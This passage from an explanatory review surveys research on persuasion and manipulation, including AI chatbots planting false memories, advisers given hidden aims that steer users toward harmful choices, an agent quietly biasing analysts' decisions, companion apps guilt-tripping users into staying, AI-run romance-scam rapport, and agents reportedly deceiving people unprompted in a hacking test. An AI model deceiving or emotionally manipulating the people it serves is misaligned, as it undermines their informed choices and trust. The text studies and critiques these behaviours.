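The notice about the campaign probably worked because it told people exactly which conclusion to be wary of. The warning about flattery said only that the chatbot might be wrong to agree with them, and it may have failed because people can accept that in general while believing the chatbot is right about them. They also had less reason to resist the chatbot's conclusion, because they liked it.

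A notice that makes people suspicious can also make them less likely to accept accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that warning people about an AI's political bias made it less persuasive when it challenged their misconceptions. A campaign that wanted to maintain a false belief could use the same tactic against an accurate chatbot.

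Disclosure of aims also depends on honesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosure notices should be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could misdescribe its purpose. Even an honest company may have no aim to disclose. In the voice study, GPT-4o shifted opinions on feminism without instructions to take a side, so a notice quoting its instructions would have revealed no aim.

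## How manipulation works in one-to-one exchanges

A persuader without a good argument has other ways to get agreement. She can arrange her requests so that refusing feels awkward, invent evidence, hide what she wants, or make the target reluctant to disappoint her. Experiments suggest that all of these can work on ordinary people, but that doesn't settle whether they count as manipulation. Inventing evidence clearly does. Hiding an aim is less clear, because the most striking recent result on it comes from an AI that argued honestly.

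### Sequenced requests

The foot-in-the-door technique begins with a request so small that almost anyone would grant it. Once the target agrees, the persuader makes the one she really cares about. Maya might ask Tom to sign a flood-relief charity's petition this week, and next week ask him to give the charity £20 a month.

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. According to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, their first experiment involved 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California. The large request was to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing household products. About 53% of the women who had already answered a few questions about soap by telephone agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

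In their better-known second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front yards. A W. W. Norton textbook gives the usual account, in which 17% agreed when this was the only request and 76% agreed if they had put a three-inch sign in their window two weeks earlier. The full experiment included three other small requests.

| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
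|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps with good causes. That could explain why a petition about scenery, which involved no commitment to road safety, nearly tripled agreement to a later road-safety request. A different person made the second request, so people weren't just being polite to someone they had already helped.

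Each group had only about 20 to 25 people, and later results were much weaker. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed 15 years of research in 1983, they found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader asks for far too much, waits for the refusal, and then pretends to compromise by asking for what she wanted all along. JoVE, which publishes teaching material on psychology, gives the example of an employee who asks for a 30% pay rise in order to get 10%.

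Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) stopped 72 people on a university campus and asked them to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Only 17% of those who heard this request alone agreed. Half agreed after first refusing to work as an unpaid counsellor for two hours a week for at least two years. Hearing about the counselling job without being asked to do it raised agreement only to 25%, so the contrast between the two requests didn't account for the whole increase.

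Cialdini and colleagues thought that people agreed because the persuader seemed to have made a concession and they felt obliged to make one in return. A second experiment supported this explanation. When the same person made both requests, 56% agreed to the smaller one, compared with only 11% when the smaller request came from someone else, who had conceded nothing.

This finding has held up fairly well. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the zoo experiment in Germany, and agreement was almost 20 percentage points higher after a refusal than in either comparison group. A 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique increased the number of people who said yes but had no statistically significant effect on the number who did what they had promised.

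Door-in-the-face is often manipulative, because it can depend on a false belief. The target thinks the persuader wanted the larger favour and gave it up, when she was counting on a refusal. The employee who asks for a 30% raise is a less clear case, since he would presumably have been delighted to get it, and bosses expect people to bargain. Foot-in-the-door needn't involve any false belief. If Maya sincerely wants Tom's signature on the petition and later decides to ask him for money, she hasn't deceived him, but she has if the petition is a sham meant to make him more likely to give. The experiments measured whether people agreed, which doesn't show whether they were deceived.

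### False evidence and isolation

In the United States, police may legally lie to adult suspects about evidence. Interrogators often isolate the suspect, reject every denial, and say there is proof of guilt. Under this combined pressure, confessing begins to look like the easiest way out. Innocent people sometimes confess, and a few come to believe they committed the crime.

Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) created a harmless version in a laboratory, with 75 students in the final analysis. It went as follows:

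1. A confederate read out letters, at either a slow or a fast pace, and the student typed them.
2. The experimenter had warned the student not to touch the ALT key, because this would crash the computer and lose data.
3. After a minute the computer crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. Every student at first denied it.
4. In half of the cases, the confederate said that she had seen the student do it.
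5. The experimenter wrote out a confession and asked the student to sign it. The stated penalty was a phone call from the professor in charge.

Afterwards, another confederate, pretending to wait for her turn, asked the student what had happened. Kassin and Kiechel counted students as believing the accusation if they told her without qualification that they had hit the wrong key. The researchers also asked students to reconstruct the moment, to see whether they would invent details.

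| Typing pace | False witness | Signed | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | Yes | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast | No | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Fast | Yes | 100% | 65% | 35% |

The false witness influenced students' beliefs most when the students were typing too fast to be sure which keys they had pressed. Someone who hears an invented statistic about a subject they know little about is in much the same position.

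The accusation was also easy to believe, since anyone might brush a key by accident, and little was at stake. When Jessica Klaver and colleagues (2008) accused people of pressing a key well away from the others, fewer of them signed a confession. People could not as easily come to believe that they had committed a burglary. But real interrogations can last much longer. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo (2004) collected 125 proven false confessions in the United States. The interrogations whose length was known averaged about 16 hours.

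Lies may not be necessary to produce a false confession. In experiments by Jennifer Perillo and Kassin (2011), the experimenter said only that the computer had recorded every keystroke and that somebody would check the record later. This bluff produced about as many false confessions as a false witness did. Some innocent people found it reassuring and signed confessions because they expected the record to clear them.

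Kassin and Kiechel's experiment doesn't show what role isolation played, because none of the students had a friend in the room who could say, "I was watching, and you didn't touch it."

Using the false witness is manipulation on nearly every definition, because she plants a false belief to get a signature. But in the slow group with a witness, 89% signed and only 44% seemed to believe the accusation. About half of the signers had therefore given in without being convinced, which is closer to pressure than to deception.

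A chatbot can have a similar effect on a witness's memory. Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then answered questions on a form, another answered a chatbot with scripted questions, and a third answered a chatbot that used a language model. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. The researchers also instructed the language model to confirm people's answers and elaborate on them, so it would tell someone who accepted the detail about the car that they were right.

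People interviewed by the language model gave false answers to about 36% of the misleading questions, roughly 1.7 times the rate with the form and over three times the rate in a control group that had no misleading interview. Psychologists have used leading questions to distort memories since the 1970s, but the chatbot also gave people immediate, personal confirmation of each mistake.

A later experiment from the same group suggests that false details are more likely to distort memory when they come up in conversation. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people read news articles and then either read a summary or discussed the article with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots included false details. The misleading chatbot produced more false memories than the misleading summary.

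Neither study proves that people pictured the false details. A participant who isn't sure how the robbers arrived might reasonably take the interviewer's word for it, and a memory test would record this as a false memory. The researchers in both studies also told the model to mislead people. The results show that a deliberately misleading interviewer can lead people to report false details, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot would plant false memories by accident.

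### Hidden aims

An adviser with a secret interest in the outcome can manipulate someone without lying. A financial adviser on commission, for example, can praise the fund that pays him the most and leave out the others. Because the client asked for help and the adviser appears to be giving it, the client drops the caution they would bring to a sales pitch.

Sabour and colleagues tested this with 233 people recruited in China and through Prolific. Each person considered three imaginary situations, either purchases (such as a weight-loss drug) or emotional problems (such as a fight with a close friend). For each situation, the researchers designed four options, one that was best and three that were harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price that hid a subscription. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing,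 venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The researchers gave GPT-4o one of three sets of instructions. In the first, it was a neutral adviser that had to help the user. In the second, it had a hidden target, one of the harmful options, and was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. In the third, it had the same hidden target and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

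| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden target | Hidden target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures. The ones in the table come from the results section, and they fit the paper's overall average for purchases, 49.4%, while the abstract's do not.)

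The list of tactics made no difference to these choices, so Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough. But the adviser without the list was still given the user's personality traits and told to consider their emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. A capable model with those instructions can presumably come up with guilt trips by itself. A better test would give the adviser only the hidden objective.

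When the adviser had the list, it mostly used the pleasant tactics on it. In conversations about emotional problems, 46% of its replies tried to make the user feel good and 5% used guilt. For purchases, the leading tactics were pleasure (30%), changing the subject (23%) and justification (16%), and only 4% of replies contained made-up information. Users rarely objected. At least three-quarters of those with a manipulative adviser called it helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the hidden target. For emotional problems, the figures were about 10% and 8%.

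The size of the effect is uncertain for three reasons. A move from one harmful option to another counted as a harmful shift, so the 61.4% includes people who had already chosen badly. The study had no group without an adviser, so the gap between the neutral and manipulative versions combines the harm done by the manipulative version with the help given by the neutral one. The purchases were also imaginary, so nobody lost money by choosing the subscription.

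Still, this is manipulation by most definitions. The AI posed as a helper while trying to steer people towards something bad for them, and few of them noticed. The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from tricks and how much from ordinary one-sided argument, such as describing a fitness tracker's good points and leaving out the fee.

A study from the AI company Anthropic separates the two better, because its AI had a hidden preference but was supposed to argue for it honestly. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts spend about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory programme had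 helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or closing it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions in the analysis on which competent people could differ: whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, which statistical comparison to use, whether to include all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and whether to give big farms more weight. A coin flip determined which side of each question the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for its side, never to distort the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

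The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Put another way, an option was about 86% likely to win when the agent favoured it and 14% likely when the agent favoured its rival:

86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

That is a very large effect by the standards of persuasion research, though most of the analysts probably had no firm opinion. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

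The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 points), which was not statistically significant. The earlier choices seem to have mattered more. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from which side the agent had taken on the four analytical decisions, compared with 61% for always guessing the more popular recommendation. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and with 50 people the figure is rough. Still, it makes sense that someone who controls what an analysis measures has a lot of control over its conclusion.

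The analysts' own accounts showed little of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. None of the analysts guessed that somebody had assigned the agent its views.

The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The study used one task, with invented data and no consequences. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started, which is a minor weakness. The agent also favours some options when nobody assigns it a preference. KIberblick reports that it picked the same five in 91% of such runs. A thousand analysts who used it separately might therefore all lean the same way, each thinking the choice was their own.

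Whether the agent manipulated anyone depends on the definition. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably class its arguments as rational persuasion, because it told no lies and used no emotional pressure, and both options were reasonable. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition suggests that the agent did manipulate the analysts, because they couldn't have known that a coin flip had determined its opinions. Noggle's account also gives some support to this view, because an analyst who thinks "the agent has looked at the data and prefers this method" has a false belief caused by the set-up. But most people who hire an adviser accept advice on questions where they have no view of their own, and this isn't normally called manipulation. It is safest to say that the agent influenced the analysts very effectively and that most of this influence went unnoticed.

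In each of these experiments, somebody had given the AI its aim. But according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in a UK government hacking test in July 2026 tried to deceive real people online without being told to.

### Attachment

Leaving a conversation is hard when the other person seems hurt that you are going. Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, can take advantage of this when a user says goodbye. The AI replies with something that makes leaving feel rude or tempts the user to stay, and the user sends another message.

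Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps for emotional manipulation. They used a language model to play users who chatted for a while and then tried to leave. In more than a third of 1,200 farewells, the companion responded with one of six manipulative tactics. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or said that they would be lonely. Others hinted at a secret or a photo that the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described themselves grabbing the user by the arm. One app, designed for mental wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so it is possible to build a companion without them.

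The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion and said goodbye. The companion answered some with an ordinary farewell and others with one of the tactics. The manipulative replies increased the number of messages people sent afterwards by up to 14 times. The effect is less dramatic than that ratio suggests, because hardly anyone keeps writing after an ordinary goodbye. Replies that aroused curiosity worked best, such as a hint that the companion had something to show. People also stayed because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages, which counts against the defence that users stay because they are having a good time.

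People can stay to argue with a needy chatbot without being fooled by it. Many participants recognised the tactics as manipulative, and the needier tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. The hidden-influence definition would therefore miss some of the clearest cases. Noggle's account handles them better, because guilt about leaving a program that will not miss you doesn't suit the situation, and someone who meant to go to bed but keeps typing is acting against their own better judgement. However, the participants had only just started talking to their companion. Regular users might be more attached and find it harder to leave, or might be so used to the tactics that they ignore them.

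In a romance scam, the scammer contacts a stranger, often through a text message that seems meant for someone else, and spends weeks building a friendship or romance. Eventually the scammer mentions an investment that has done well, persuades the victim to put in a small sum, shows them fake profits, and asks for more. Much of the work is tedious chat, and the criminal groups that run these scams often force trafficked people to do it.

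For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of these operations and concluded that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that AI could take over. Many groups already used language models. The researchers also had 22 people exchange messages with an AI and a human operator for a week, without telling them that one of the two was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% to agree and the humans 18%. Participants also trusted the AI more.

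The sample was so small that those percentages amount to about ten people against four. The request was also much smaller than a real scammer's, since installing an app costs nothing and a scam victim may lose their savings. The experiment does support the claim that a language model can keep up a friendship by text for a week and then use it to get a favour. In most of the research on rapport, by contrast, warmth did little to make an AI's arguments more persuasive. Friendship may be more useful for getting favours than for changing people's minds about politics, but no study has compared the two directly.

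The trust in this experiment came from manipulation, because participants thought they were getting to know a person. Installing the app may have been harmless, but they did it as a favour to someone who didn't exist. The AI may simply have replied faster and shown more interest than the humans did, so the result doesn't show that it was better at lying.

### How law and developers define harmful manipulation

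Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

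The law's wording is "the objective, or the effect", so a company can break it without intending the harm, and no one has to work out what a language model intends. Whether a system is legal then depends on the harm. An AI that talked someone into buying a dangerous fake medicine could easily be illegal. A companion that extends a chat by five minutes probably would not be, unless regulators could show that the extra minutes add up to serious harm, such as a lonely teenager losing sleep every night. The agent in the Anthropic study would almost certainly be legal, since it was honest and steered people between reasonable options.

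The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to how developers can comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, with particular attention to conversations over many turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Under this definition, developers must consider whether a model could let a gang rob 100,000 people at once, while a lone scammer who uses a chatbot to rob one pensioner is a matter for the police.

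AI developers handle the risk of manipulation differently. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and said it would address the problem through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning.

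Those frameworks concern harm on a very large scale, so they offer little guidance on a single conversation. Rules for a model's everyday behaviour come closer to the philosophers' definitions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Its rule of thumb is that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out. The analysts in Anthropic's own experiment might well have been upset to learn that their agent's opinions had been assigned by coin flip.

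## How long the effects last and whether they occur in everyday use

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's opinions right after a conversation that researchers arranged and paid for, so they don't show whether the effect lasts, whether people act on it, or whether such conversations would happen in everyday use. Suppose Maya convinces Tom on Sunday evening that the flood-relief charity deserves £20 a month. By Christmas he may have returned to his old opinion, or he may still agree with her but never have set up the payment. The conversation also happened only because Maya rang him and he had time to listen.

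Studies that follow people over time suggest that most of the effect of one conversation disappears within months. AI can get people to sign petitions and give away small sums, though the arguments that change the most opinions aren't the ones that produce the most signatures. In an eight-week trial of everyday use, a chatbot that secretly argued for a political position barely changed users' opinions.

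### How quickly opinions drift back

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone who had been a target in their contest between AI and human persuaders. Of them, 2,782 rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5–10 months later | 95% confidence interval (later effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
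| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, which may have disappeared completely. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and many participants didn't return, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

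Shorter follow-ups have found that much more of the effect remained. One month after the first experiment in the levers study, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change that a conversation with GPT-4o had produced, or three or four of about nine points.

How long a chatbot's effect seems to last can depend on how researchers measure it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had 5,198 Americans either talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watch an unrelated video. On a five-point scale that averaged three questions, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 points to 0.21 after five weeks, so 57% of it remained. The teacher's video had almost the same effect at both times. But the chatbot's effect on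 the share of people who supported the policy fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so only 38% remained.

Velez and colleagues tracked the decline more closely in a side experiment with 4,423 people who had signed up to use their chatbot. For about a week in July 2026, the chatbot had secret instructions for conversations about social media, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The researchers paid users to discuss the subject with it. Afterwards, people who got the one-sided version were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those who got the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.101 SD three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth week to the eighth, and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.

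One belief lasted longer than the rest. Eight weeks later, people who had heard the one-sided case were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. This was one of five questions, so the result may be due to chance, but a belief about the facts could plausibly outlast the opinion it supported. Long after he has lost interest in giving, Tom may still remember that the charity publishes its accounts.

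The length of the wait explains much of the difference between these studies, but the effect can't fade at a constant rate. If people lost 60% of it every month, as the levers study might suggest, almost nothing would remain after ten months:

12.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 points

The contest study found an effect of 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect fades early and the rest fades more slowly. The social-media results roughly follow this pattern until the last survey.

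How long an effect lasts probably also depends on the subject. When an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, the effect lasted two months without significant decline, and deep canvassing reduced prejudice for at least three months. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence about 9/11 is wrong may never hear it defended again, but a person who changes their mind about immigration will hear the other side on the news within days. No experiment has tested this explanation by tracking several kinds of belief after the same kind of conversation.

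At least some of the change was probably real, since few people would keep giving a polite answer for ten months. The 11 points may have disappeared because people forgot the arguments or later heard better ones, or because some were never as convinced as they said.

### Signing and giving

An action can matter even if the opinion behind it soon fades, because a signed petition stays signed. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to sign real UK petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, pig farming and child poverty. Their two experiments involved 14,779 people. In the treated groups, the AI tried to get each person to sign and was instructed not to reveal that aim. The control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations averaged seven minutes.

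To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The AI raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The persuasive AI had smaller effects on money. In the first experiment, participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave about 8p more of it to the organisation behind the petition. Participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The AI increased the number of clicks by only 2.3, and this increase was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

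The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people to sign. The table shows four of them.

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Free choice from all the strategies | 23.7 pp |
| Helping people plan when and how to sign | 21.2 pp |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 pp |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Giving facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, although it still added 16 points. Similarly, in the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue moved support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other prompts, but the increase in signatures was about the same (12 points, compared with 13).

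Hackenburg and colleagues go further and conclude that effects on opinions and actions are unrelated. They found correlations (where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly) of 0.05 across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. But the second estimate is very imprecise because it uses only eight averages. By the usual formula, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The direct comparisons between strategies, in which the researchers randomly assigned thousands of people, are more convincing.

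One likely reason for the mismatch is that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If Tom already thinks flood relief is a good cause, more facts about floods won't help much. Maya would do better to ask him to set up the payment while they are still on the phone.

A successful request doesn't necessarily make the next one easier. About four and a half months after the contest between Claude and professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and asked how much they would donate to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable lasting effect on the amount. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

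### Elections

Voting is the action that causes the most concern, but the best-known election experiments did not measure it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had an AI argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. About two months before the 2024 US election, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about ten points.

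These figures measure changes in people's stated preferences, not votes cast. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris still prefers Trump by a wide margin. Judging by the other follow-ups, two months is also long enough for much of the effect to fade. A conversation just before an election would be more likely to change a vote, especially for someone who was nearly undecided.

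### Eight weeks with a secretly opinionated chatbot

Before a chatbot can persuade anyone about an issue, the issue has to come up. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and most of the other features of commercial products, to find out how often that would happen. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After those who signed up had used the chatbot for about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

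- **Covert persuasion.** For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally.
- **Ordinary use.** Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction.
- **One overt conversation.** The remaining 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

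They all earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The researchers chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have fixed views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs, bills and taxes.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.069), while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On one question treated as a ballot, covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

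Basic income rarely came up. Five weeks into the experiment, a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics about money to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It also sometimes hedged, particularly when assigned to argue against the policy, so only 44% of the group ever received an argument for the assigned side.

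### Why the effect was so small

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people who never saw an argument. Researchers can't simply drop those people, because users who like to discuss jobs and taxes may differ from the rest, and the comparison would no longer be random. When few people receive a message, the average shrinks accordingly:

Effect of assignment = share of people reached × effect on those reached

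If an argument moves everyone who hears it by ten points, but only one person in ten hears it, the average change is one point.

Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share who received an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing by this share gives the effect on those it reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

People who received a covert argument moved only a fifth as much as those who had the overt conversation, so the rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the gap. If the arguments had worked as well as the conversation, the effect of assignment would have been about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36).

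One reason is that participants heard so little about basic income. In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised it, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 with the overt chatbot. Timing may also have mattered. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot had an effect of about 0.10 SD. These people were not a random group, but the result fits the rapid early fading in the social-media experiment.

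Hearing the argument slightly more often did not seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to make the argument. The top third had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.8, but the top third's opinions did not change more. Both averages are very low, so this doesn't rule out an effect of hearing an argument every day.

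Secrecy alone can't explain the smaller effect, because the social-media experiment was also covert and its immediate effect was five times as large. The main difference is that the researchers in that experiment had paid people to discuss social media, so the chatbot could argue at length without waiting for a chance to raise the subject.

People with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it felt biased or was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 to 0.13 SD. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by 0.11 SD, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but it might also lose more users.

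### What it costs to reach a voter

A campaign could instead argue openly and pay to find an audience. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot, then divided the cost per conversation by the five-point effect that remained after five weeks in their experiment.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
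| The same, plus a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

They estimated that persuading one person with video adverts costs $100, which makes the chatbot look like a bargain. But that result depends on an uneven assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would be just as persuasive outside a survey, while an advert would keep only 1% of its effect. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected adverts to keep 14%, which would give an effect of 0.7 percentage points. At $50 per thousand views, the cost would then be:

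$50 ÷ (1,000 × 0.007) ≈ $7 per persuaded person

On that assumption, adverts would be about seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost $340 or more per persuaded person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may make the chatbot look more cost-effective than it is, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than those who came from Meta. A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who changed their mind about college fees, which may not change how they vote.

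Finding enough people may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a reward, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Better models would persuade more of the people who reply, but wouldn't necessarily increase the number who do. Campaigns can also message voters directly, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI for two-way text conversations with them.

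### Influence without a hidden aim

A chatbot may also change people's views when nobody has told it to. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policies with one of six popular models, or chatted about travel instead. The models had no instruction to persuade. After discussing policy for about ten minutes, 44% of people said their views had changed.

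Individual ratings moved by about one point on average on a scale from 0 to 10, some up and others down. Some of that movement was ordinary change over time. The average net shifts across all participants were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers tell the AI to persuade.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these shifts with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both. This is mildly reassuring because many people consider such polls a fair way to change minds, although an AI could reach the same result by worse means. The six models also had very similar effects. If that holds more widely, switching chatbots would do little to protect someone from a slant they share.

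The researchers paid people to have these conversations and gave them a policy to discuss, so this was still not everyday use. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) came closer to everyday subjects by starting from Reddit questions about mental health, marketing, politics and how things work. Language models played both sides of its 6,000 conversations. When the AI had no instruction to persuade, all but three of its 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same questions.

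This finding is less alarming than it sounds because the list of 40 techniques includes logical appeals, encouragement and inviting someone to reflect. It would be hard to write a helpful answer that used none of them, and a long reply is more likely to include one. The conversations involved no real users, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone's views changed.

### Whether survey experiments overstate the danger

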